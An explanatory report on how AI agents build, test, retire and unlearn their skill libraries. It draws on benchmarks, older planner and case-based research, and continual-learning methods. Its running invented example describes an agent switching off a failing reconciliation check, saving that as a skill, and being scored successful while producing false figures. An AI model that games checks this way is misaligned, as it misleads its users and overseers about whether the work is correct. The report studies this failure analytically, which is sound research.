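# How AI agents can test, retire and unlearn the skills they write for themselves

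## What is a skill library, and what can be wrong with a skill in it?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools to run commands, read files, query databases and send messages. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and they normally don't change between tasks. The agent therefore loses what it worked out when the session ends, unless it saves it. One way to save it is as a skill, which is a procedure written as text, code or both that an agent can load on a later task. The saved skills make up the agent's skill library.

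People still write many skills by hand, but agents can also write their own, so an agent may act on a skill that no person has read. A mistake in the skill returns each time the agent loads the file. A person or a program therefore has to find the flawed skills in the library, test changes to them and take the bad ones out of use.

### The loop from task to skill

In an invented example, a company's agent prepares a monthly sales report. In March the agent runs a script that exports the month's orders, adds them up and compares the total with the accounting ledger. This comparison, called a reconciliation check, is meant to catch missing refunds and orders counted twice. The totals differ, so the script stops with an error. The agent reruns it with the check switched off, fills in the report template and emails the result before the deadline. An automatic scorer marks the run a success because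 the report exists, has all its sections and arrived on time.

The record of that run (inputs, actions, tool calls and final answer) is its trajectory. The evolution method is the component that adds, edits, merges or deletes skills based on past runs. It is often another call to a language model. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses its own version in its experiments, in which a model reads each trajectory separately and lists patterns that led to success and patterns that led to failure. The model then merges these lists, group by group, until one remains, and turns that list into a skill. Applied to the March run, such a method could easily list "skip the check when it fails" as a pattern that led to success.

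In April someone asks for the new report. Retrieval, the step that chooses which skills to load for a task, picks the sales report skill, and the agent follows it. If the totals disagree again, the agent skips the check without the trial and error it needed in March. The scorer records another success, which counts in the skill's favor when the evolution method next evaluates an edit.

*They Are Not Static*, Li's survey of 94 papers up to April 2026, lists ten ways to edit a skill library. An evolution method can add, refine, merge, split or prune skills, distil runs into a skill, turn a concrete procedure into a template, chain several skills together, rewrite a skill outright, or change how readily retrieval picks it. Almost no system does all ten. Li puts most weight on the point where a proposed edit becomes part of the library, because models easily generate plausible skills and only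 a check at that point filters them. In the sales example, the only check was a scorer that never read the ledger.

### What a skill file contains

Many agents now share one file format. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with a file called SKILL.md in it, which opens with a few labelled fields and continues with instructions in ordinary prose. Two of the fields are compulsory: a name, and a description of up to 1,024 characters covering what the skill does and when to use it. Optional folders hold scripts, reference documents and templates. The invented sales skill might look like this:

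```
---
name: monthly-sales-report
description: Builds the monthly sales report from the order
  database. Use when someone asks for monthly sales figures.
compatibility: Requires Python, the order database and the ledger
metadata:
  version: "1.0"
---
1. Export the month's orders with scripts/export_orders.py.
2. Compare the total with the ledger (scripts/reconcile.py).
3. If the comparison fails, skip it and continue.
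4. Fill in assets/template.xlsx and email it to the sales director.
```

An agent reads such a file in stages. At startup it loads only the name and description of every installed skill, roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. It opens a skill's instructions once it decides that the skill fits the task, and the scripts and reference files only as it needs them. The format has no separate field for the conditions under which a skill applies, so the agent relies on the description to decide when to use it. A vague description can leave a good skill unused or bring a bad one into the wrong task.

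Dependencies go in the optional compatibility field, and the version number goes in free-form metadata. The format has no field for lineage, the record of which runs and earlier skills a skill was made from. Li points out that ordinary version control does not fill this gap, because it records who edited a file and when, but not which run or test justified the edit. Someone who opened the sales skill a year later could not tell that step 3 came from a single bad day in March.

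Most skills are also mostly prose. For *SkillsBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) cloned 767,430 public skills and found that 59.9% consisted of one file, SKILL.md. These skills have no separate program to test, only instructions for a model to interpret.

### Voyager and its successors

Histories of skill libraries usually start with Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposed a goal, such as crafting a stone shovel, wrote a program to reach it, and revised the program in response to error messages and feedback from the game. A second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the agent had met the goal. If it had, Voyager stored the program in its library, indexed by a short description. After four failed rounds, it moved on to another goal. For each new goal, Voyager retrieved the five programs whose descriptions matched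 best, and new programs could call old ones.

Wang and colleagues also ran Voyager without its library. In a fresh Minecraft world with unfamiliar tasks, the full system made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, after an average of 19 rounds of prompting. Without the library, it succeeded in two of three attempts and needed an average of 36 rounds. The three other tasks took an average of 18 to 21 rounds with the library and 26 to 30 without it. Three attempts per task is a small sample, and the library gave no advantage on an easier goal, making stone tools, which took 11 rounds with it and 9 without.

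Skills have since changed from programs like Voyager's to folders of instructions that work across products. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode load skills through the same open specification. In March 2026, *EvoSkill* still described most skills as hand-authored, but some current agents manage the files themselves. Nous Research's documentation for its Hermes Agent, *Skills System*, states that the agent can modify or delete any skill, and its skills folder holds both skills that came with the product and skills the agent wrote.

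Researchers have studied how to add skills more than how to correct them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) coded 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found more work on accumulating and retrieving that information than on governing it, recovering from errors in it or giving it up.

### Do skills that models write help?

The basic measure of a skill is its gain, which is a model's score with the skill minus its score on the same tasks without it (its unaided score). SkillsBench measures gains on tasks such as analysing flood risk or reading financial filings, each with a test script that determines whether the agent passed.

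*Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a widely circulated comparison from SkillsBench, giving a gain of 0.0 percentage points for skills written by models and 16.2 for skills curated by people. The February 2026 version of SkillsBench does report 16.2 for curated skills, but it reports a loss of 1.3 points for model-written ones. The June version covers 87 tasks and 18 pairings of a model with a harness, the program that runs its tool loop. In that version, curated skills raised scores by 16.6 points on average. Li and colleagues tested self-written skills on three of the pairings, and all three scored well below their level without skills.

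| Experiment | Agent | No skill | Model-written | Human-curated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, June | Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Li and colleagues, June | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Li and colleagues, June | Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |
| Tao and colleagues, October, written before the task | Codex, GPT-6 Luna | 45.5% | 42.9% | 56.4% |
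| Tao and colleagues, October, tested and revised | Codex, GPT-6 Luna | 45.5% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

In the June experiment, the model wrote these skills outside the loop described above. One session wrote the skill before anyone had attempted the task, under instructions not to solve it, and a fresh session then did the task. Li and colleagues also found a problem besides bad content. They audited a small set of runs and found ten by Codex and Gemini CLI in which the second session never listed, read or mentioned the skill.

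Tao and colleagues' method tests and revises skills as it builds them. It starts from a near-empty skill, runs it, diagnoses the failures from the trajectories and tries up to four revisions, each of which has to pass an independent review. The resulting skills beat human-curated ones by 4.3 points overall. But on nine finance tasks they scored 26.7%, below both the 28.9% reached without skills and the 37.8% reached with human-curated ones.

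Huang and colleagues ran the closest test to an agent learning from its own past. Six models each did half of the tasks in five domains, five models turned the trajectories into skills, and the original six used those skills on the other half. Scores rose in 75% of the combinations and fell in 25%. On household tasks in a simulated environment, scores fell in 47% of the combinations. Whether a skill helped or hurt could depend on which model wrote it. On a web-search test, a skill that GPT-5.4 distilled from the runs of the small model Qwen3.5-9B raised that model's score by 10.7 points, while one that Gemini 3.1 Pro distilled from the same runs lowered it by 5.7. The models that performed best also didn't write the best skills. GPT-5.4, for example, had the highest unaided score on spreadsheet tasks but wrote the least useful spreadsheet skills.

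So models can now write useful skills, but an untested one may still fail to help. Two further results suggest caution about reported gains. *Learning by Doing* (2026) compiled skills from verified runs and found that they raised scores by 11.0 to 18.2 points on tasks from one benchmark that the source agent had already passed. On a separate set of 30 tasks that the agent had never passed, the gain was 0.6 points, with an interval from −2.2 to +4.0, so some of the benefit comes from repeating solved problems. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that handing an agent the right skill gives an upper bound, because a deployed agent must first find that skill in a library.

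### Five kinds of flaw

A skill can be wrong. One SkillsBench task asked for the mass of a scanned object. The model wrote in its skill that the file's coordinates were in millimetres, and included a thousandfold conversion in the script. Two runs used the script without checking it and reported a mass off by three orders of magnitude, although every other step was correct. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so whether this skill counts as wrong depends on which version of the test is used.

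Other skills have gone out of date. Li observes that when tools, models or rules change, a skill can remain valid as a file while its instructions no longer work. If the invented company moved its accounts to new software, the sales skill would keep querying the old ledger. Outdated skills are hard to notice because they often raise no error. As Zhang and colleagues put it, the agent fails more often, which looks the same as a run of harder tasks.

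A skill can also be sound in general but misleading in some contexts. Even with the curated skills, which the benchmark's reviewers had checked for quality, scores fell on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Li and colleagues trace the losses to skills that prescribe one correct but heavy method without saying when it applies or offering a simpler fallback. In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) tested 31 public web-development skills on 50 projects and found that a skill's rank with one model only weakly predicted its rank with another. They conclude that even when a skill matches a task, it is only a hypothesis that the skill will help on that project with that model. Skills made from a single success are especially likely to mislead in this way, since one run gives little indication of where the procedure stops working.

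Redundant skills duplicate another skill or explain how to do something the model already does well unaided. Each may be harmless alone, but retrieval in a large library tends to go by surface similarity, and Zhang and colleagues describe near-duplicates crowding out the skill the agent needs. Li's survey puts the decline in retrieval at roughly one hundred skills when the agent searches them as a single flat list, though the threshold varies between studies.

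Last, a skill can work and still be unsafe. It completes the task and passes the agent's tests, but does something harmful or risky that the tests don't measure. The sales skill is an example. Wrong, outdated and misleading skills tend to lower scores, so a maintainer who watches scores has some chance of catching them. But skipping the reconciliation check raises the score, because the report now arrives on time every month, even when its figures are false. Skill misevolution is the whole sequence in which an agent saves an unsafe procedure as a skill, later retrieves and follows it, and causes harm.

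### Ideas from older fields

Program synthesis is the automatic writing of programs that meet a stated requirement. One branch of it, library learning, finds pieces of code that recur in solved problems and saves them as named functions, so that later programs are shorter and easier to find. A skill library also saves solutions for reuse, but its skills can be paragraphs of instructions, which have no exact meaning that a computer could check.

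Regression testing comes from software engineering. Programmers keep a set of tests and run it after every change to check that what worked before still works. In a skill library, a regression is a task the agent could do before a change but fails after it. A regression suite is the set of tests a skill must pass before a change to it enters the library.

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a neural network to lose old abilities when it trains on new material, because the training overwrites the weights those abilities depended on. An agent with fixed weights cannot forget in this way, but edits to its skill library can still make it worse at old tasks, which is called capability erosion.

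Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Deleting the stored data is not enough, because training has already changed the model. The same distinction applies to skills. Retiring a skill means stopping retrieval from selecting it, whether or not the file stays on disk. Quarantining it means placing a reversible hold on it until someone decides what to do with it. Unlearning it means also removing its influence, including from anything derived from it. Suppose the invented agent had written a quarterly report skill by copying steps from the monthly one. If someone deleted the monthly file, the quarterly skill would still skip the same check.

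## What did earlier learning systems find about deleting what they had learned?

In the 1980s, researchers working on planners found that stored knowledge could be harmful. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. It can solve many problems by trying everything, but this is slow, so researchers let planners save rules from solved problems and use them to skip unpromising branches of later searches. Some planners became slower, because checking which rules applied before each decision could take longer than the search the rules avoided. This became known as the utility problem.

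In *The Role of Forgetting in Learning* (1988), Markovitch and Scott tested a program that learned to find routes through networks of possible states. Most of what it learned did more harm than good, even though it was correct and came from similar problems. Deleting learned items at random sometimes improved performance substantially.

### Minton's measure and the PRODIGY planner

PRODIGY was a planner that learned from its own decisions. It used its description of the domain to prove why a choice in a past problem had succeeded or failed, then stored the general conditions of the proof as a rule. The rule was complete and correct as long as the description was.

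Correctness therefore gave no reason to delete anything. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, used an economic test instead: the total benefit of applying a rule must exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. Minton's measure puts this in one line:

utility = average saving × frequency of use − cost of checking

The lecture notes *Explanation-Based Learning* define the frequency as the probability that the rule applies when the planner checks it. Suppose a rule takes 10 milliseconds to check and saves 400 milliseconds of search when it applies, but applies in only 2% of checks. Its utility is 0.02 × 400 − 10, or −2 milliseconds per check, so deleting it would make the planner faster. A rule that takes just as long to check and saves only 50 milliseconds, but applies half the time, has a utility of 0.5 × 50 − 10, or +15 milliseconds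 per check.

Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, points out that most earlier systems that learned from explanations did not weigh the time spent checking a rule against the time it saved. PRODIGY monitored each new rule while solving further problems and discarded it if checking it took longer than the estimated time it saved. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, a review of Minton's book on the system, reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules it solved problems two to three times faster in three domains (stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling a workshop), close to the speed-up from rules written by hand. Discarding rules and rewriting them to be faster to check were both critical to that result.

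Zito-Wolf also notes that when several rules contribute to the same saving, the monitor can credit part of it to useless rules and then underrate the good ones.

### COMPOSER's test for keeping a rule

PRODIGY estimated how much time a rule would save from a single example and assumed that rules did not affect one another. *COMPOSER* (Gratch and DeJong, 1992) showed that these shortcuts could leave the planner up to ten times slower than before it learned any rules. The system it introduced, also called COMPOSER, tested each new rule provisionally until it had enough evidence to judge it.

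During the trial, the planner checked whether the rule applied but did not act on it. After solving a problem, COMPOSER found the branches that the rule would have cut, added up the time the planner had spent on them and subtracted the time spent checking the rule. The result was the rule's value on that problem. COMPOSER then averaged these values over successive problems until the average was far enough from zero:

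|average value| > a × s / √n

Here n is the number of problems, s is the standard deviation of the values, and a depends on the confidence required. Gratch and DeJong used 90%, for which a is about 1.64. If a rule saves 8 milliseconds per problem on average, with a standard deviation of 40, the test needs about 68 problems. If the average saving is only 2 milliseconds, the test needs more than 1,000, because the number of problems grows with the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the average saving.

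COMPOSER dropped a candidate rule whose average was clearly negative. When one or more candidates had clearly positive averages, it adopted the best one and discarded its statistics on the others, because those had been collected with the old set of rules. The new rule could change how the other candidates performed, for instance by cutting a branch that one of them would also have cut.

Gratch and DeJong compared COMPOSER with other ways of choosing rules in three domains, using 100 training problems and 100 test problems and repeating the procedure eight times. COMPOSER produced the fastest planner in every domain. In one domain it adopted no rules, apparently because none helped, while PRODIGY's method kept one that took a lot of computation to use.

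Gratch and DeJong also tested a shortcut based on the structure of rules. Etzioni's *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990) had traced PRODIGY's success to rules whose explanations were nonrecursive, meaning that proving a condition did not require proving another instance of the same condition. When Gratch and DeJong kept every rule of that kind, they got the worst results in all three domains. The best rules were nonrecursive, but so were many harmful ones, so this property could not replace measurement.

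PALO, a more cautious statistical method, was designed never to exceed the error rate its user set, but it adopted nothing within the 100 training problems. With many more examples, it beat COMPOSER in one domain. Gratch and DeJong thought it would eventually do so in others, but with much more learning time.

A rule with negative utility overall may still help on some problems. *Information Filtering* (Markovitch and Scott, 1993) gives the example of Lassy, a system that stored proved results to speed up programs in the logic language Prolog. The stored results did most harm when the system tried them on subgoals that were going to fail anyway. The remedy was to block their use on subgoals that were likely to fail and keep them for the rest. The equivalent for an agent's skill would be to narrow the conditions under which the agent retrieves it.

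### When deletion removes the only solution

A case-based reasoner stores solved problems, called cases, and handles a new problem by retrieving a similar case and adapting its solution. If it deletes a case and no remaining case is close enough to a new problem, it fails, whereas a planner that deletes a useful rule can still solve the problem by slow search.

Smyth and Keane, in *Remembering To Forget*, argued that this makes Minton's measure dangerous for such systems, because a case that is rarely useful may be the only one that solves a certain kind of problem. They defined a case's coverage as the set of problems it can solve, and a problem's reachability as the set of cases that can solve it. Since nobody can list all future problems, they used the stored cases as a sample of them.

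These sets yield four classes:

- A **pivotal** case is one that no other case can solve.
- An **auxiliary** case covers only part of what some other case that can solve it also covers.
- A **spanning** case links areas that other cases cover, and becomes necessary if one of those cases goes.
- **Support** cases form a group with identical coverage, so the system can lose all but one of them.

In the following invented library, each letter stands both for a stored case and for the problem it came from.

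| Case | Problems it can solve | Cases that can solve its problem | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B | A | Pivotal |
| B | B, C | A, B | Spanning |
| C | C | B, C | Auxiliary |
| D | D, E | D, E | Support |
| E | D, E | D, E | Support |

Deleting case C is safe, because case B still solves problem C. Deleting case D is then safe too, because case E still solves problem D. The remaining cases, A, B and E, solve all five problems, but B is now essential because nothing else solves problem C. Deleting case A would have been a mistake at any point, yet Minton's measure could easily rank it first for deletion if problem A comes up only once a year.

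Smyth and Keane's policy, footprint deletion, removes auxiliary cases first, then support cases, then spanning ones, and pivotal cases only when nothing else is left. A variant uses Minton's measure to choose among cases of the same class. They tested both on a small system that valued houses, which began with 50 cases and could solve all 160 test problems. They let it learn new cases but capped the library at 75, so it had to delete one case for each new one. With either footprint policy, the system could still solve every test problem. Random deletion cut the share it could solve to 86%, and deletion by utility cut it to 80%.

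In this experiment, deleting cases by a measure of usefulness did worse than deleting them at random. The experiment used one small system, and Smyth and Keane call the results preliminary. Their policy also depends on stored cases resembling future problems. If they don't, a case that looks redundant may be the one needed to solve a later problem.

### Keeping programs that shorten other programs

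Library learning systems, which save recurring pieces of code as named functions, use a different criterion. They keep a piece of code if adding it to the library reduces the combined length of the library and all the solved programs, rewritten to use that library.

Saving a fragment of code as a function reduces the total number of symbols only if several programs share it. Suppose a fragment of 12 symbols appears in five programs, taking up 60 symbols. Defining it once takes 12 symbols and each call takes 3, so the new total is 12 + 5 × 3 = 27. If the fragment appears only once, the total rises from 12 to 15, so the system leaves it in the program.

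DreamCoder is the best-known system of this kind. It measures length by probability, so a program made from common parts counts as short. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) cite it in *LLM Library Learning Fails* as an example of successful library learning, noting that it learned to edit text and draw figures by building complex functions from simpler ones. Among its successors, Stitch finds shared fragments with a faster search, and LILO uses a language model to help write the programs and to give the fragments readable names.

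DreamCoder worked with at most 236 tasks, while Cropper (2019), in *Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs*, studied a growing library over as many as 20,000. His system, Forgetgol, learned logic programs from examples and could reuse each one as a building block for later programs. Every extra block adds combinations to search. With p blocks, m templates for a clause, at most j conditions in a clause and n clauses in the program, there are up to (m × p^(j+1))^n candidate programs. For programs of three clauses with two conditions each, halving the number of blocks makes this bound 512 times smaller.

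It is hard to choose which blocks to delete without losing one that a later program needs. Cropper proved that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. He tested two approximations. Syntactic forgetting expands every learned program into its basic parts and deletes any program that duplicates another. Statistical forgetting estimates how likely a program is to be reused and compares the expected amount of searching with and without it.

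When the system that remembered everything planned a robot's moves, the share of tasks it solved fell by less than one percentage point after 8,000 tasks. When it built Lego structures, its performance worsened markedly after 12,000 tasks, and by 20,000 it solved only about 80%. With syntactic forgetting, the system solved all the tasks in both settings, and at 20,000 tasks it learned programs two to three times faster than the system that remembered everything.

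Statistical forgetting did about as well as remembering everything. It rarely forgot anything, because the size of the target program dominated its estimate of the search effort. The simpler method succeeded because these libraries held many exact duplicates. Cropper notes that this method would forget nothing in a library where every program was different.

In this report's terms, Forgetgol also retired the programs it forgot rather than erasing them. It stopped using them as building blocks in new programs but kept their definitions in case existing programs still called them.

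### How often do language-model systems reuse what they store?

All these methods assume that a system uses what it saves. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked this assumption for two language-model systems that do mathematics. LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs and saves lemmas, small proved statements meant to help with later proofs. TroVE solves word problems by writing Python programs and saves functions from those programs.

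LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them, about 6%, appeared in the prompts that led to successful proofs. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. TroVE's final libraries held 15 learned functions. Across 3,201 questions, its correct answers reused only two of them, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice.

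LEGO-Prover and TroVE were both reported to be more accurate than their baselines, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues prevented reuse to see whether the gains would disappear. With a separate library for each problem, LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer of the 12 sampled problems. TroVE could no longer import stored functions but kept its 15 attempts per question. Its accuracy on number theory rose from 25.8% to 29.0%, and it did better without reuse in three of the four subjects tested. The researchers attribute most of the original gains to retrying failed steps and to taking a majority vote over many attempts.

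The 2025 follow-up ran LEGO-Prover with newer models and found no lemma reused word for word. It also compared the system with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method without a library. At first LEGO-Prover seemed better with two of the three models. But because it had to maintain its library, each attempt used about six times as much computation as Draft-Sketch-Prove with the GPT-4o models and 14 times as much with o3-mini. When both methods used the same amount of computation, the advantage largely disappeared.

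| Model (share of test problems) | No library | LEGO-Prover, same attempts | LEGO-Prover, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (20%) | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini (10%) | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini (all) | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |

Mathematics problems may offer little to reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that TroVE's questions were too diverse and that standard Python libraries already provided the parts they shared. Agents that repeat similar work use their libraries more. In *SkillAny* (2026), an agent running on GPT-4.1 invoked retrieved skills in 31% to 56% of its steps, depending on the website. *LAGO* (2026) reports that 78.8% to 86.4% of the sub-procedures its agents ran came from the library, but cautions that this rate measures retrieval, not whether the retrieved content helped.

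Most skills in a library may go unused even when reuse is frequent. In *SEAR* (2026), where models write programs to control simulated robots, the most popular tenth of skills accounted for 40% to 68% of all uses, and the final programs imported only 16% to 21% of the skill files available to them. Reuse also depends on the model. On *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex kept a fairly small library and used it often, while the older GPT-4o built a larger one and used it less.

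The house-valuation experiment suggests that low use alone is a poor reason to delete a skill. Poor early results are not enough reason to delete a whole library, either. In *SEAR*, one model, Kimi-k3, scored 26 points lower with its library than without it during the first seven steps of its curriculum, but 24 to 35 points higher from step 28 on.

### What carries over to text skills

The older systems mostly stored correct knowledge. PRODIGY proved its rules, a proof checker verified LEGO-Prover's lemmas, and Forgetgol's programs had to fit their examples. Tadepalli and Natarajan's *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions* describes the assumption behind much of this work, which is that the system could in principle solve its problems by brute force, so learning only had to make it efficient. A bad rule in such a system wastes time, while a bad skill in an AI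 agent can also produce a wrong answer or a harmful action.

Text skills have no comparable guarantee. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, examined 138,133 public skill files and detected at least one defect in 91.8% of them. Their criteria came from the format's specification and advice on good practice, so many of these defects concern how an agent finds or reuses a skill. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many skills contain false instructions, but it does show that most skills receive little checking before people share them.

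Minton's measure can still work if it counts errors as negative savings. Suppose a skill saves an agent three minutes on every run, but in five runs out of 100 it causes a mistake that takes someone two hours to correct. Over 100 runs, the skill saves 300 minutes, but correcting its mistakes takes 600. A log that records only how long the agent took would still show a clear benefit, because it leaves out the time spent on corrections.

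COMPOSER's way of measuring value is harder to apply to text skills. It could estimate a rule's effect from one run because the rule would only have removed branches from a search the planner had already recorded. A text skill can change anything the model does after reading it, so a maintainer can't tell from one run what would have happened without the skill. The maintainer has to run the same tasks with and without it. Gratch and DeJong rejected that approach for planners because it took too much computation, but researchers now use it to measure a skill's gain. Gratch and DeJong's reason for discarding old statistics also applies to skills, since a new skill can make an existing one redundant or interfere with it.

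Coverage also matters for agents' skills, but a language model can do many tasks without any skill. An agent is therefore partly like a planner, which can still solve problems after deleting what it learned, and partly like a case-based reasoner, which may not be able to. Deleting a chart skill at most slows the agent down if the model already knows how to make a bar chart, but deleting the only record of how a company codes its refunds may make that task impossible. Before removing a rarely used skill, a maintainer should check whether the agent can still do its tasks unaided or with another skill.

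Removing duplicates also helps text libraries, but Forgetgol's exact comparison doesn't work on prose. Separate runs in *SEAR* produced the same concepts under different names, and two paragraphs can describe the same procedure in different words. Two paragraphs can also look almost identical but differ in one important condition. A program or person comparing them has to judge what each one would make an agent do.

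None of these methods tests whether a useful procedure is unsafe. The sales report skill from the previous section saves time, applies every month and takes little time to check, so it would score well on Minton's measure. Every report that arrived on time would add to the evidence in its favor in COMPOSER's test. If it were the only skill for that report, footprint deletion would protect it as a pivotal case.

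## Can an agent whose weights never change still forget?

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training a neural network on a new task overwrites weights that an earlier task needs. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, note that training on a mix of examples from both tasks avoids the problem, because the network can then settle on weights that suit both. But this requires keeping the old examples and training on them again for each new task.

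An agent with fixed weights can still lose capabilities, because its behaviour also depends on the text it reads. In experiments from 2026, agents could fail at tasks they had previously completed once their skills or notes changed, even though the model stayed the same.

### Holding important weights in place

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation. While the network trains on task B, the method adds a penalty for moving weights away from the values they had after task A:

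total loss = loss on B + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures error. θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after task A, and Fᵢ estimates how much performance on A depends on it. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

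Suppose λ is 1 and moving either of two weights by 0.5 would help equally with task B. If the first weight has an importance of 8 and the second has an importance of 0.5, the penalty is ½ × 8 × 0.5² = 1 for moving the first but only 0.0625 for moving the second. Training will therefore mostly move the second weight, and performance on task A will drop less.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, making each new task by scrambling the pixels in a different fixed order. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally protected the first task fairly well but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. When the penalty was larger for weights that mattered more to earlier tasks, the network learned the new tasks and kept the old ones. In another test, one network learned ten Atari games, each scored up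 to a maximum of 1 for playing at human level or better. Without the penalty, its total score across the ten games never reached 1. With the penalty, it learned to play several of them.

Huszár (2017) argued in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* that the method's penalty is poorly justified for more than two tasks and may count the data from earlier tasks twice.

### Measuring the effect on old tasks

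Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced a measure called backward transfer. For each earlier task, it takes the score at the end of all the learning and subtracts the score just after the system learned that task. It then averages these differences:

backward transfer = average of (final score − score just after learning the task)

In this invented example, a system learns tasks A, B and C in that order.

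| Tested on | After learning A | After learning B | After learning C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| Task B | – | 75% | 80% |
| Task C | – | – | 90% |

The system's score on task A fell by 15 points after it learned the task, and its score on task B rose by 5. Backward transfer is (−15 + 5) / 2 = −5 points. Task C does not count, because the system learned nothing after it. A negative value means that later learning lowered scores on the earlier tasks on average. But the average can hide a large loss on one task if scores on others improved.

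Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured forgetting on 20 tasks in which a network recognised digits rotated by different angles. An ordinary network that saw each example once had a backward transfer of −8 points. When it went through each task's examples five times before moving on, this fell to −40 points, because more training on each task further worsened its performance on the others. Their method stores some examples from each old task and adjusts any update that would increase the error on them. Its backward transfer was +5 points with one pass and −2 with five.

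The measure uses only test scores, so it also works for an agent with fixed weights. A maintainer can run the old tasks with the library as it stood when the agent learned them, run them again with the current library, and take the difference between the scores.

### Why skill libraries seemed to avoid the problem

Wang and colleagues presented Voyager's library as a way to reduce catastrophic forgetting. Voyager never trained GPT-4 but saved each working program separately, so learning to make an iron pickaxe left the program for a stone shovel unchanged. *Memento-Skills* (2026) builds on the same idea by keeping the model fixed after its initial training and confining all further learning to an external store of skills.

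Training a model's weights on new skills can erode its old ones in a way that adding a skill file to a folder does not. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) trained a model on one family of skills after another so that it could use them without reading any files. Its performance on an old family could fall to zero within a few training steps of moving to a new one. At first the model could still carry out an old skill when the system pointed it to the right one, but further training eroded that ability too.

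The argument covers the files but not the agent's use of them. The agent has room for only some of its stored text in each task, and a new skill may displace an old one, conflict with it or distract from it. Ding and colleagues describe this as the same failure of backward transfer, through retrieval instead of weights. *LifeMem* (2026) measured it in systems that store past runs. As tasks accumulated, a system that kept its runs in one unorganised store began to retrieve irrelevant ones and did worse on earlier tasks. Sorting the runs into separate clusters reduced the losses.

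### Overwriting in a library of limited size

Voyager's library could keep growing, but many systems cap theirs to save space and keep retrieval manageable. Once such a library is full, adding a skill means removing an old one. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the agent's work changes.

Their agent solved mathematics problems with a library of at most 30 skills and retrieved the five most relevant for each problem. A language model periodically analyzed the failures and wrote up to three new skills. When the library was full, the system deleted the least-used skills. The agent worked through 500 algebra problems, then 500 in geometry and 500 in number theory, carrying its library from one subject to the next.

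The agent rarely used its algebra skills during the geometry problems, so their usage counts fell behind and the system deleted some of them. With GPT-4o mini, the algebra score kept falling as the agent moved through the later subjects. Deleting by usage has the same weakness that Smyth and Keane found in their case library. A skill that the agent doesn't need this month may be the only one that works for next month's tasks.

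Yu and colleagues also tried a version that makes deletion harder. It checks each new skill against a record of what the library could already do before admitting it, merges related skills to free up space, and protects skills that have often proved useful. The table gives the scores on separate test problems after all three subjects.

| Model and version | Algebra | Geometry | Number theory |
|---|---|---|---|
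| GPT-5 nano, ordinary | 84.3% | 58.9% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 nano, preserving | 85.9% | 59.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, ordinary | 82.6% | 50.8% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, preserving | 84.4% | 51.1% | 76.1% |

The preserving version did better in all six comparisons, but only by 0.3 to 2.6 points. Yu and colleagues used at most 1,000 test problems per subject, and even with that many, chance alone typically shifts a score of 85% by about one point. The largest improvements were in number theory, the last subject, which the agent had had no opportunity to forget. Merging and checking skills may therefore have improved the library overall, as well as protecting old abilities.

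A related test isolates forgetting better. The model was again fixed, but the agent kept a file of strategy notes instead of skills. Yu and colleagues measured the agent's accuracy on three older subjects before and after it added notes on geometry. Average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.6%, but only to 83.3% when the system protected notes that had repeatedly helped.

The best-known figure from this work, an improvement from 41.8% to 52.8% on simple customer-service tasks, comes from an experiment in which the system rewrote the agent's workflow, not its skills. The workflow is the fixed sequence of steps and prompts that the agent follows on every task. The ordinary version of the system kept adding checks for hard cases until the workflow rejected valid actions on easy ones.

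Yu and colleagues present their method as a general form of elastic weight consolidation that penalizes changes to whatever supported old tasks. Their proof assumes that the system can change in arbitrarily small steps, as weights can. A skill library loses a whole skill at once, so the proof applies to it only by analogy, and the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

### Harm from skills that are present

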